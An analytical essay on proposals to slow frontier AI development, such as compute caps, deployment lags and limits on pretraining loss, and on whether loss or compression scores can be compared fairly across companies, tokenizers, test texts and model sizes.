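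It is also hard to decide what counts as capabilities work. A project to find errors in training data, for example, might make a model both safer and more capable. Larsen and Dean would count it as capabilities work, but they admit that there are many borderline cases. In the fuller version on their project's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) say that their basic auditing method isn't robust enough, but that extra measures could reduce the error to about 6%, even if companies try to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing, a company that reported 15% might really be using 21%. Companies could also misclassify work or use outside computers without lying outright, so Goodhart's law applies to this approach too.

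### Deployment lags

Stein-Perlman's second choice is a deployment lag. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) defines a six-month lag, for example, as a rule that companies may do AI research only with models at least six months old, or with newer models that are no more capable than those. A lag is meant to weaken the loop in which each new model helps build the next. The paper also describes a freeze, under which no model above a chosen capability may do AI research.

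They rate compute caps as about as good as lags or slightly better. They would ideally have both, because a cap works at once and a lag has longer-term benefits. Romeo Dean also co-wrote the compute-cap proposal, so the comparison isn't neutral, but they consider the two options close enough to favour whichever is more feasible.

Amodei's waiting period is also a deployment lag, but it lasts only days. Kaplan's proposal therefore overlaps with Stein-Perlman's second choice, and the two may differ more on how long to wait than on the principle. A freeze would also bring back the need for a yardstick, since someone would have to decide which models were too capable.

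Lags also need checking. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could break almost any restriction on research by using unmonitored computers. Verified disclosures are therefore useful even to people who don't want a compute cap.

### A partial defence of loss

David Manheim, whose post Stein-Perlman was answering, replied that loss is harder to manipulate than most other plausible metrics. He accepts that a company could easily manipulate it by sabotaging its score on a particular dataset, so his defence is strongest for companies that are not trying to cheat. Kaplan doubts that this is enough, because even developers who don't intend to cheat would have reasons to make training choices that happen to raise the loss.

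Manheim thinks loss may be a better measure than its rivals, but he doesn't think it can support a limit by itself. He strongly agrees with the critics that a limit on pretraining alone is insufficient. Given the risk, he would rather begin by stopping all training until there are agreed rules.

### The questions of fact

Some of these disagreements are about values, such as how much delay is worth accepting for a given reduction in risk. But many turn on facts:

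- How much ability can reinforcement learning add to a base model whose loss stays the same?
- Is a strong base model with light reinforcement learning safer than a weak one with heavy reinforcement learning?
- As base models improve, do monitors improve fast enough to keep up with them?
- Can a company raise its loss without harming its products, and would an auditor notice?
- Do dangerous capabilities appear at predictable values of loss, or of any other general measure?
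- How much do training methods improve while a limit holds models at a fixed capability?
- How far can AI research advance without more computing power?
- Can auditors reliably tell capabilities research from other work?
- What evidence would show that it is safe to lift a limit?

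## Whether scores from different models can be compared

Pachocki wants a metric that people can track across companies, so a loss of 0.70 would have to mean the same at OpenAI as at Anthropic, and the same next year as this year. Raw losses aren't comparable in this way. According to Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, difficulty of comparison comes first among the four weaknesses he names. Simple arithmetic removes the part of the difficulty that comes from units, but not the rest, which comes from what each company put into its training data.

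### Correcting for tokenizers

Two models can have the same total loss on a text but different losses per token. Suppose each has a total loss of 200 nats on the same 1,000 bytes, but the first model's tokenizer cuts the text into 250 tokens and the second's cuts it into 200. Their losses are then 0.8 and 1.0 nats per token. Both compress the text to about 289 bits, or 0.29 bits per byte, so they are equally good compressors. But a rule forbidding any per-token loss below 0.9 nats would stop the first model and allow the second.

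On the day Pachocki's proposal came out, David Manheim pointed out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Without adjustment, a comparison would therefore put Anthropic's models much closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI's staff replied that the adjustment isn't hard. Manheim accepts that the proposal allows for this, but thinks a company acting in good faith shouldn't leave its rivals to explain why a common rule needs adjusting to be fair.

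OpenAI is right about the arithmetic, but an outsider could not convert the losses on its chart without knowing how many bytes of the company's private code an average token covers. Kaplan sensibly put the two companies' losses on separate charts.

OpenAI's own series may have the same problem. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer, and GPT-4o moved to o200k, which has about twice as many tokens. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for the change. A larger vocabulary includes longer tokens, so the same text needs fewer of them and each takes more nats to encode on average. If o200k needs 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, a model that compressed the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91.

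A missing correction would therefore hide 0.05 of progress. At the pre-2026 rate, loss would take over two years to fall that much, so part of the flat stretch after GPT-4 could be false. The switch happened long before February 2026, so it cannot explain the steep fall since then. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the same 13 scores in bits per byte.

*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) points out that even in bits per byte, each score reflects the model and its tokenizer together. The tokenizer also affects how much text fits into a given number of tokens. If a test limits context to 4,000 tokens, a model whose tokens average four bytes gets 16,000 bytes of text, while one whose tokens average three bytes gets only 12,000. Extra context makes text easier to predict, so a fair test has to give every model the same stretch of text.

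Larsen and colleagues raise a harder case, in which a company stops training models purely to predict the next token and instead trains them to predict several tokens at once or fill in blanks. Such a model could be just as capable but have a worse next-token loss, and converting to bytes wouldn't correct for that.

### How the choice of text changes the ranking

If a developer doubles the share of code in a model's training data, the model trains on more libraries, naming habits and common bugs, and its loss on code falls. Its loss on novels may stay the same or rise, because novels now make up a smaller share of that data, but a chart of loss on code would show progress either way.

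Tan and colleagues' results contain a striking example. They scored 80 open base models on text published in July 2026, using the compressed size as a percentage of the original size, so that 10% equals 0.8 bits per byte. These are their scores for three models of similar size:

| Model | English fiction | News | Mathematics papers | C++ | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 9.85% | 7.99% | 7.07% | 4.37% | 5.62% |
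| Qwen3 14B | 9.89% | 8.35% | 5.93% | 3.44% | 4.52% |
| RWKV7-G1J 13.3B | 9.30% | 8.01% | 6.13% | 3.59% | 4.42% |

Alibaba's Qwen3, released in 2025, compresses Python into files a fifth smaller than those of Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, but it compresses news slightly worse. Training data is the most likely reason, since Qwen models do consistently well on code and scientific papers, while the RWKV7 family does best on general text. The choice of test text can therefore change how much progress a chart shows, and sometimes whether it shows any.

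Across all 80 models, scores on different kinds of text correlate strongly, with coefficients from 0.80 to 0.97. But much of that correlation arises because large models beat small ones on every kind of text. Tan and colleagues also calculated the correlations with a general factor removed (the model's overall score according to their text, its size according to their chart). Scores on code still correlated with scores on scientific papers, at 0.84, and news with fiction, at 0.81, but the correlation between code and news was −0.015. So a model that is unusually good at code for its general strength is no more likely than any other to be unusually good at news.

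That limits how much Ivanov's experiment supports OpenAI's choice of code. Ivanov found that switching between code, web pages and a mixture made little difference to the link between loss and capability. But the models ranged from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and such large differences in size could hide the effect of differences in training data. The experiment suggests that code is an acceptable test for ranking a very mixed group of models, but we can't use it to work out how much of one company's improvement in one year came from training on more code.

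### Why Patel and Han avoided loss

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Jerry Han ran into this problem when they studied whether pretraining had improved mainly through better data or better models. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), they took one published model recipe (the architecture and training details) and one public body of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They then trained small models using different combinations of the two, such as an old recipe with new text.

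The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo-2's. The 2019 text was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. Recent collections such as UltraFineWeb draw on scrapes of the whole internet and are filtered far more elaborately, for example with a classifier trained to pick out pages that make models better.

Patel and Han considered it obvious that they couldn't compare these models by their loss on a fixed dataset, because the models had trained on different data. A fixed text would have favoured the model whose training data most resembled it. A model trained on filtered pages might answer questions better and still be worse at predicting the messy pages the filter removed. They used OLMES instead, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. The benchmark scores were noisier than loss, so they trained models repeatedly from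 different random starting points.

They found that better data had cut the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. The gains were mostly independent of each other. A simple model that added the effects of data and recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores.

This is a problem for a yardstick based on loss, because most of the progress in their experiment came from changes in training data, which also make losses on a fixed text hard to compare. The result may not hold for the largest models, though. The experiment's biggest training runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of the 10²⁶ threshold in American state laws. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for big models, which have the capacity to learn from poor text as well as good. They also think that better recipes mattered mainly because they made very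 large training runs possible, which an experiment with small models can't measure. Benchmarks have a similar problem, since some training text resembles the test questions more closely than others.

Larsen and colleagues are more relaxed about comparison and think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for testing every frontier company. That would end the confusion over which text each company used, but someone would still have to decide how much of the dataset should be code. When Tan and colleagues give their 14 categories equal weight, RWKV7-G1J 13.3B beats Qwen3 14B by 6.31% to 6.53%, but Qwen3 wins on C++ alone. Neither weighting is the correct one, and companies would have good reason to argue about the weighting if a limit depended on the result.

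### How contamination lowers the loss

A shared dataset would also have to stay out of everyone's training data. Suppose a model's true loss on new code is 0.90, but 5% of the test set also appeared word for word in its training data. If the model has memorized those passages so well that its loss on them is only 0.05, its measured loss is:

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.86

The error of 0.04 equals about three months of progress at OpenAI's 2026 pace.

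Near copies have a smaller effect than exact copies but are harder to find. If a programmer copies a public function and renames its variables, a model that memorized the original will predict almost everything correctly except the first appearance of each new name, yet a search for identical strings may find no match. Tan and colleagues reviewed earlier research and concluded that searching for matching words isn't enough to detect contamination. They also cite evidence that the same overlap raises some models' benchmark scores more than others', although it doesn't necessarily change the models' ranking.

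Later quotation is a particular problem for a chart that covers several years. A passage may be new when someone puts it in a test set, but then turn up in articles, forum posts and other people's code, which the next model trains on. Contamination of a fixed test set therefore tends to grow with each generation of models, so comparing an old model with a new one makes progress look faster than it was.

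OpenAI's private codebase is much less likely to be in training data than a public web page, since web crawlers can't reach it. But some overlap is still possible. Its programmers may have borrowed public code, and the company might release some of the codebase as open source. If programmers wrote parts of it with the help of OpenAI's own models, later models in the same family might also predict it unusually well.

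These faults are possible, but none is known to exist in OpenAI's data. The larger drawback of private code is that outsiders can't check it for overlap. Rivals also can't get scores for their base models unless OpenAI shows them the code or they let OpenAI run the test.

### What Uncheatable Eval measured

Uncheatable Eval instead uses public text that is too new for the models to have trained on. For the July 2026 edition, Tan and colleagues collected 500 samples in each of 14 categories: fiction, news, English and non-English encyclopedia articles, five fields of scientific papers, and five kinds of code and documentation. They removed very short, garbled and near-duplicate samples. They then shortened every sample until it fitted within 3,584 tokens under each of eight tokenizers, so that all the models received the same text.

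The best overall score among the leading models was 6.00%, or 0.48 bits per byte, from Google's Gemma 4 31B. Larger models generally compressed better, roughly according to this formula, where *P* is the number of parameters in billions:

compression rate (%) = 3.200 × *P*^−0.290 + 5.328

It predicts a rate of about 8.5% for a model with 1 billion parameters, 7.0% for 10 billion and 6.7% for 20 billion. Size alone accounts for 91.5% of the variation between models. The typical error is 0.29 percentage points, about as much as a 10-billion-parameter model would gain by doubling in size.

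The constant in the formula, 5.328, is the predicted rate for an infinitely large model and should not be read as the entropy of the text. When the researchers fitted the same kind of curve to only the best models at each size, the constant fell to 5.016, and they expect that new models could change it again.

#### The effect of context length

The researchers gave 54 of the models longer stretches of scientific papers, up to 32,768 bytes, and measured how well each model predicted the text at each position. Three models of about the same size differ in design. Qwen3 8B uses attention, which gives it access to every earlier token. RWKV7-G1J 7.2B is recurrent, so it keeps a running memory of fixed size. Falcon-H1 7B combines both methods. In the table, a negative gap means better compression than Qwen3's.

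| Model | Change in rate per doubling of position (points) | Gap to Qwen3 at 1–2 KiB (points) | Gap to Qwen3 at 16–32 KiB (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | −0.426 | 0 | 0 |
| Falcon-H1 7B | −0.454 | +0.025 | −0.082 |
| RWKV7-G1J 7.2B | −0.314 | −0.067 | +0.367 |

RWKV7 starts slightly ahead of Qwen3 and ends well behind it. Falcon-H1 starts behind Qwen3 and ends ahead, though the shift is smaller. A short test and a long test would therefore rank the three models differently. The gap on long documents also depends on training, since RWKV7 models fell less far behind Qwen3 when their developers had trained them on stretches of 16,384 tokens instead of 4,096.

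Context also has a large effect on the scores. The three models' rates fell by 1.3 to 1.8 points between the shortest and longest ranges. That is similar to the gain from going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters, which is about 1.6 points by the formula above. A company could report quite different losses for the same model and text, depending on how long the pieces were. Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, says that a lower loss indicates better prediction when the text and the test procedure are the same. A common standard would have to specify the amount of context as part of that procedure.

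#### The correlation with MMLU

Tan and colleagues also gave all 80 models MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Each model's answer was the letter from A to D to which it assigned the highest probability. The rank correlation between MMLU accuracy and compression on nine categories of scientific papers and code was −0.884, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.942 to −0.783. A value of −1 would mean that a better compressor was always a more accurate model.

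The correlation hardly depended on which text was used. It was between −0.853 and −0.883 for each of the nine technical categories, and −0.871 for all 14 categories together. Like earlier findings, this supports compression as a rough guide to ability. But the models in the main results range from half a billion to 36 billion parameters, so many of the comparisons are between a strong model and a much weaker one. Companies that shared a limit would need to compare a few leading models that are close in ability, and a high correlation across such a wide range doesn't show that loss can tell those models apart.

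### What fresh text cannot rule out

Text published in July may contain older material. A scientific paper may have circulated as a draft months earlier, and a new code file may include an old library. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee their text is absent from the training data, because information about publication dates and training cutoffs may be incomplete and the training data may include other copies.

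Part of any newer model's advantage on new text may also come from up-to-date knowledge rather than ability. A model whose training data ended in June 2026 will predict July's news better than one whose data ended in 2023, even if it reasons no better, because its data includes more of the names in that news. Llama 2's good score on news is more remarkable given its older training data.

Once the held-out text is public, new models can train on it, so Tan and colleagues have to replace it regularly. But each new edition has its own entropy. If the best model scored 6.0% in one edition and 5.8% in the next, the models might have improved or the text might have been easier to compress. The only way to tell is to test the old models on the new text. Anyone can do this with open models, but for closed models, the company would have to keep its old base models and either run the tests itself or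 give an evaluator access.

### Whether the bend in OpenAI's curve is real

All of these errors bear on Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve in OpenAI's chart, a slow decline until early 2026 and a steep one since, is an artifact of the measurement. Ord also objects to the use of code. In Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artifact but considers it possible, noting that the held-out set is small.

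Random noise from a small test set is an unlikely explanation. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham describe a fixed dataset, so a hard file raises every model's loss and mostly cancels out when we compare two models. Suppose the set had only 100 files, and the improvement from one model to another varied between files with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error of the average improvement would be 0.1 ÷ √100, or 0.01. At the fitted rate, loss fell by more than ten times that standard error between February and November 2026.

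A bias that affects newer models more than older ones is harder to dismiss, because it wouldn't average out. If OpenAI greatly increased the share of code in its training data around the start of 2026, loss on code would have fallen faster than loss on other text. Contamination could have the same effect, especially on a small test set. In a set of 100 files of equal length, five leaked files would be enough to cause the 0.04 error in the earlier example.

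The bend may also be real and have a simple explanation. Commenting on METR's analysis in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the methods it had accumulated, and then used computing power it already had for several larger training runs over five or six months. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat. It would produce a flat stretch and then a steep fall without any measurement error. It would also give us reason to doubt that the steep fall will continue, because OpenAI could use up its backlog only once.

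According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers noted in December that OpenAI's loss departs from its earlier trend while the Epoch Capabilities Index does not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens, which could let loss and capability scores diverge even if both measurements are sound. An artifact in the loss data could also explain the mismatch.

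OpenAI could test Ord's worry by scoring the same 13 base models on fresh text of several kinds. If loss on fiction and news also began to fall much faster in early 2026, a larger share of code in the training data would be a poor explanation for the acceleration.

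## General-purpose compressors and the length of the model's own description

Ordinary file-compression programs can also shrink text they have never processed before. Some compress text nearly as well as a language model does, even though they can't answer a question or write working code. A forecaster may therefore doubt that compression measures ability at all.

A model's size is another reason to doubt its compression score. A program can reproduce a test file perfectly by containing a copy of it, and a model with billions of parameters has plenty of room for one. Compression contests account for this by adding the size of the program to the size of the compressed file, and one could correct a language model's score in the same way.

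### Compressing text without understanding it

gzip looks for repeated strings. Suppose a file contains the phrase "general-purpose compressor" twice, 500 characters apart. When gzip reaches the repeat, it writes an instruction to go back 500 characters and copy 26. The instruction takes about 20 bits, while the phrase itself takes 208. gzip also uses Huffman coding, which gives shorter codewords to the characters and instructions that occur most often. According to Delétang and colleagues, it can look back only 32 kilobytes, so a phrase that last appeared a chapter ago costs the full price again. A paraphrase saves nothing.

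PAQ, a family of compressors from the computer scientist Matt Mahoney, predicts a file one bit at a time. Many small models each estimate the probability that the next bit is a 1. One model might count what followed the last three characters when they appeared earlier in the file, and another might do the same for the last word. A small neural network combines the estimates, and arithmetic coding uses the combined probability to produce the compressed file.

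The network typically works with log-odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)):

log-odds of the mixture = weight₁ × log-odds₁ + weight₂ × log-odds₂ + …

Suppose one model gives a 90% probability that the next bit is a 1 and has a weight of 0.8, while another gives 60% and has a weight of 0.3. The program adds their weighted log-odds, 0.8 × 2.20 + 0.3 × 0.41, to get 1.88, which corresponds to a probability of 87%. If the next bit is a 1, encoding it takes 0.2 bits. The program then adjusts the weights to favour the models that predicted well. This method is called context mixing, and cmix extends it with more models.

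Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs by how small they can make the first gigabyte of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia. The totals include the decompression program:

| Program | Method | Total size | Bits per byte | Time to compress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nncp | Transformer | 107.3 MB | 0.86 | 2.8 days |
| cmix | Context mixing | 108.2 MB | 0.87 | 7.2 days |
| paq8px | Context mixing | 125.1 MB | 1.00 | 3.4 days |
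| gzip | Repeated strings | 322.6 MB | 2.58 | Under 2 minutes |

nncp uses a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most large language models, and it beats cmix by less than 1%. But nncp is no chatbot either. It starts untrained and learns only from the file it is compressing.

Delétang and colleagues tested three sizes of Chinchilla, a pretrained DeepMind language model from 2022, on the same gigabyte. The 1-billion-parameter version reduced the file to 11.3% of its size, the 7-billion version to 10.2% and the 70-billion version to 8.3%. By comparison, cmix reduces it to 10.8%, which beats the smallest Chinchilla and saves about 97% as many bytes as the largest. Most of the possible savings apparently come from spelling, common phrases and repetition, so any gain from a large model's knowledge of the world has to be in the last few percent.

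The conditions favoured cmix, though, because it could learn from the whole gigabyte, while Delétang and colleagues gave Chinchilla 2,048 bytes at a time with no access to earlier pieces. When they restricted gzip in the same way, its compressed file grew from 32.3% of the original to 48.1%. For LZMA2, the stronger method in the 7-Zip program, the figure rose from 23.0% to 50.0%. cmix would presumably do much worse under this limit too. Testers don't let a language model train on held-out text as it goes, so a held-out test is more like the restricted version, and ordinary compressors compete poorly with language models on it.

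The remaining part of the objection is that equal compression doesn't imply equal ability. A developer could mix a language model's predictions with those of a PAQ-style program that tracks repetition, which might lower the loss a little without making the model better at anything else. In *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, Mahoney (2006) argued, much as Hutter and Legg did a year later, that ideal text compression would amount to passing the Turing test. Even if that is right, better compression doesn't always bring a program closer to passing.

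### What DeepMind measured in 2023

Delétang and colleagues also tried their language models on data that the models had hardly trained on, if at all. They prepared a gigabyte of greyscale image patches and a gigabyte of recorded speech, and compared the models with PNG and FLAC, the standard lossless formats for images and audio. The models are old now, but the results remain the usual starting point for this debate. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, and the last column adds the size of the model:

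| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Wikipedia, with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% | 32.3% |
| PNG | 42.9% | 58.5% | 32.2% | 42.9% |
| FLAC | 89.5% | 61.9% | 30.9% | 89.5% |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% | 17.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 8.9% | 53.4% | 23.1% | 1,408.9% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% | 14,008.3% |

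Without counting its own size, Chinchilla compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC, although it was trained mainly on text. (The paper's abstract gives even better rates, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech.) Delétang and colleagues explain the result by in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its input without changing its parameters. After a few hundred pixels, Chinchilla could predict the next ones fairly well.

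The small transformer, trained only on Wikipedia, compressed text far better than gzip but more than doubled the size of the images, because its predictions were confidently wrong. Its compressed file was about twice the size of Chinchilla's on text and four and a half times the size on images. Unfamiliar data therefore distinguished a narrow model from a general one much better than familiar data did, which suggests that a compression yardstick should include unfamiliar data.

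The ranking reverses in the last column, which counts the size of the compressor itself. gzip takes up only a few kilobytes, so including it barely changes its result. Chinchilla and its compressed file together take up 140 times as much space as the original file.

### Why contests count the program

The last column uses a two-part code. A sender who can't assume that the receiver already has the model must send the model first, followed by the data in compressed form. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) gives the total for data *D* and model *M* as:

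L(*D*; *M*) = L(*M*) + L(*D* | *M*)

L(*M*) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and L(*D* | *M*) is the number needed to describe the data once the receiver has the model. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is to choose the model with the smallest L(*M*) + L(*D* | *M*).

Suppose a coin is tossed 1,000 times and lands heads 900 times. A model that treats heads and tails as equally likely needs almost no description, but encoding the tosses with it takes 1,000 bits. A model that gives heads a 90% chance might take 10 bits to describe, and encoding the tosses takes another 469, for a total of 479. A model that lists the result of every toss predicts the data perfectly, so encoding the tosses takes no further bits, but the list itself takes 1,000. By this principle, the 90% model is best because it captures the coin's bias in a short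 description and so has the smallest total.

The Hutter Prize scores an entry by adding the size of the compression program to the size of a self-extracting archive. Its sample has grown from 100 megabytes of Wikipedia to the same gigabyte that Mahoney uses. Entrants may tune their programs to this one file, but the programs can't use a graphics processor, more than 10 GB of memory or any outside data. According to the prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, the record is 110.8 MB, which Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set in September 2024 with a version of cmix.

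The Hutter Prize's FAQ, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, explains why a bit of program has to count exactly as much as a bit of archive. If program bits counted half as much, an entrant with the coin tosses could put the finished 479-bit message inside the program and have it count as only 240 bits. Everyone would move the data into the program, and the score would no longer reward finding patterns. If program bits counted more than archive bits, the best choice would be a generic predictor that had learned nothing in particular about the data.

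The same page gives contamination as a reason to be sceptical about testing on held-out text instead. Even if the organizers keep the test text secret, nobody can be sure that it hasn't leaked. It suggests that huge neural networks may only appear to beat the contest's records for this sort of reason.

### The arithmetic for a large model

A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB. Suppose that it compresses text to 0.8 bits per byte, a tenth of the original size. The effect of counting the model then depends almost entirely on how much text it has to compress:

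| Text | Compressed text | Model | Total | Total as a share of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | 0.1 GB | 140 GB | 140.1 GB | 14,010% |
| 1 TB | 100 GB | 140 GB | 240 GB | 24% |
| 60 TB | 6 TB | 140 GB | 6.14 TB | 10.2% |

On a 1 GB test file, the model's own size makes up nearly all of the total. gzip would give a smaller total until the text reached about 630 GB, when the model's better compression would have saved the 140 GB that the model takes up. The last row assumes four bytes per token and about 15 trillion tokens, which is what DeepSeek V3 trained on, according to Badger and Neligeorge. At that size, including the model adds only about 2% to the size of the compressed text.

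The crudest version of the claim that language models merely memorize is wrong. The model has saved 54 TB, but its parameters can hold at most 140 GB, so nearly all of the saving must come from patterns that apply across many passages.

But the same calculation doesn't protect a test against memorization. A 1 GB test file compressed to 0.1 GB would fit into less than a thousandth of the model's parameters, and memorizing the whole file would hardly change the total for 60 TB of text. To penalize memorization, the model's size has to count against the test file alone, and then every large model fails because it is larger than the file.

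### Sending the training procedure instead of the parameters

Counting two bytes per parameter may greatly overstate how much a model has learned. Many different parameter settings would work about as well, so a sender could save a lot of space by not specifying one of them exactly. Ordinary compression doesn't find this saving. When Delétang and colleagues ran gzip on the parameters of a 38-million-parameter transformer, the output was still 92.2% of the original size.

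Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, used a prequential code, which avoids sending the parameters at all. Suppose Alice and Bob both have 60,000 images of handwritten digits, but only Alice has the labels that give the digit in each image. She sends them as follows:

1. Alice and Bob set up identical untrained neural networks and agree on how to train them, including any random choices.
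2. Alice sends the first few labels without a model. With ten possible digits, each costs log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits.
3. Both of them train their networks on those labels. The two networks remain identical.
4. Alice uses her network's probabilities to compress the next batch of labels, and Bob uses his to decode them.
5. Both retrain on all the labels so far, and they repeat the process until Bob has every label.

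By the end Bob also has a fully trained network, although Alice never sent him any parameters. Learning makes the message longer because the early labels take more bits to send while the networks are still bad at predicting them.

Blier and Ollivier compared codes on the digits (a dataset called MNIST) and on 50,000 small photographs (CIFAR-10). These are the costs of the labels in thousands of bits:

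| Code | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 199 | 166 |
| Two-part code, 32 bits per parameter | More than 8,600 | More than 428,000 |
| Prequential code | 4.1 | 45.3 |

Under the two-part code, a network that classifies 98% of new digits correctly scores 40 times worse than no model. The prequential code gives a sensible result, compressing the MNIST labels to about 2% of their original length. But it is biased against large networks, which can predict worse than chance when they have little data. On CIFAR-10, one network predicted new labels better than chance after 1,000 examples, but needed 5,000 to make up for its poor early predictions.

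Memorization doesn't help in a prequential code, because the network has to predict each label before training on it. A network can learn random labels perfectly if it trains on them for long enough, but it can't predict them beforehand. The contest page recommends this kind of training for neural networks, and nncp uses it. An early version of nncp had 56 million parameters, according to *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website. At two bytes each, sending them would have added 112 MB and roughly doubled nncp's total.

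Blier and Ollivier suggested that the total length of the prequential code includes a description of the trained network. If the trained network could encode all the labels in 3,000 bits and the prequential code took 4,100, the extra 1,100 bits would be roughly the information the parameters contain about the data. Nobody had shown this rigorously until *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proved that this kind of excess is an upper bound on the description length of the parameters, provided the description uses knowledge of which parameters the training procedure tends to produce.

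The method suits language models, because a developer who uses each training passage only once can get the total by adding up the losses from the training run. It works much less well for a limit shared across companies, because each company's total would depend on its own training text. To compare two companies properly, someone would have to train both models from scratch on the same text.

### What counting size gets wrong

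Counting a model's size penalizes stored answers and explains why a small model can be the best choice for a small file. But correcting loss this way can rank a weak system above a capable one. In an extreme case, gzip beats Chinchilla on a gigabyte of text when model size is counted, but the problem also affects comparisons between large models.

Suppose one model has 70 billion parameters and compresses new text to 0.60 bits per byte, while another has 700 billion and reaches 0.55. Each model's total is the size of the compressed text plus its own weights, stored at two bytes per parameter. On 60 TB of text, the smaller model wins with a total of 4.64 TB against 5.53 TB. On 300 TB, the larger model wins with 22.03 TB against 22.64 TB. The ranking therefore depends on the amount of text, and nothing about the dangers of AI determines the right amount. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* gives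 a similar example, in which a model that is 1 TB larger and saves 0.01 bits per byte breaks even only after about 800 TB of text.

Between July 2019 and September 2024, the prize's record for the gigabyte improved by 5%, from 116.7 MB to 110.8 MB. Over roughly the same period, language models went from GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent page, to GPT-4o. A forecaster who relied on the size-counted record would have missed nearly all of that progress. The essay argues that, after 20 years, the contest has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI.

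Description length also leaves out running time. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. The rules and the training method fit into a short program, so in principle the finished player has a short description. But recreating the player from that description means repeating thousands of hours of training on specialized chips. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use this example to argue that the classical theory goes wrong by assuming unlimited computing power. The theory seems to imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, even though it had learned to play better than any human.

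A shorter description also does not show what a model can be used for, because a bit saved on punctuation counts as much as a bit saved on a step in a chemical synthesis.

Counting the model's size is mostly unnecessary when the yardstick is based on held-out text. A model can't have stored text that nobody had written when its training ended, however many parameters it has. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* would therefore stop counting size and have entrants predict next month's or next year's changes to Wikipedia, with a fixed amount of computing for each prediction. Entrants would also receive the current champion's predictions and score only for improving on them. The leaks described on the contest page are still a risk when a company reuses a private test set for years, but testing frequently on new text addresses that risk better than counting model size, which ranks gzip ahead of Chinchilla.

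### Accounting for computation

A fixed budget for each prediction is one way to bring computation in. Another is to divide by it. Yuan, Shao and Li (2025), in *Information Capacity*, compare what a model saves with what it costs to run:

information capacity = (bits saved per token + *b*) ÷ log₂(operations per token)

The bits saved are the token's original size minus its compressed size. The researchers chose a negative value of the constant *b* for each dataset and used −24 for their mixture of books, web pages, code and papers. They tested 56 open models on five datasets.

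Suppose a tokenizer averages 36 bits of text per token. A model that compresses each token to 3 bits and uses 2³⁴ operations (about 17 billion) saves 33 bits, so it scores (33 − 24) ÷ 34, or 0.265. A model that uses eight times as many operations and compresses each token to about 2.2 bits gets the same score, even though it is a much better predictor and probably much more capable.

Without the constant, scores fell steadily as models grew, so Yuan and colleagues deliberately chose values that would make scores nearly the same for every model in a series. Their formula measures efficiency, which is useful to someone choosing a model to run on a phone. A forecaster could also use one model's score to estimate how well a larger model in the same series will compress text. But a cap on information capacity would be useless for limiting how capable models become, because a company's smallest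 and largest models would have almost the same score.

Finzi and colleagues define epiplexity as a measure of how much a learner with limited computing power can learn from a dataset. They start from a two-part code, consider only programs that run within a time limit *T*, and choose the one that minimizes the sum of its own length and the expected length of the compressed data. That program's length is the epiplexity, and it represents the structure in the data. The compressed data represent what still looks random to anyone with that much computing power.

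Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from neural networks. Their simpler method uses the same subtraction as Blier and Ollivier's. For example, a training run might cover four blocks of a million tokens each, with average code lengths of 10, 5, 4 and 4 bits per token. The prequential total is 23 million bits. If the final model encodes the whole text at 4 bits per token, the text takes 16 million bits, and the remaining 7 million are the estimate of what the model learned. This is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the network had 10 million parameters at 16 bits each, storing them directly would take 160 million bits, over 20 times as much.

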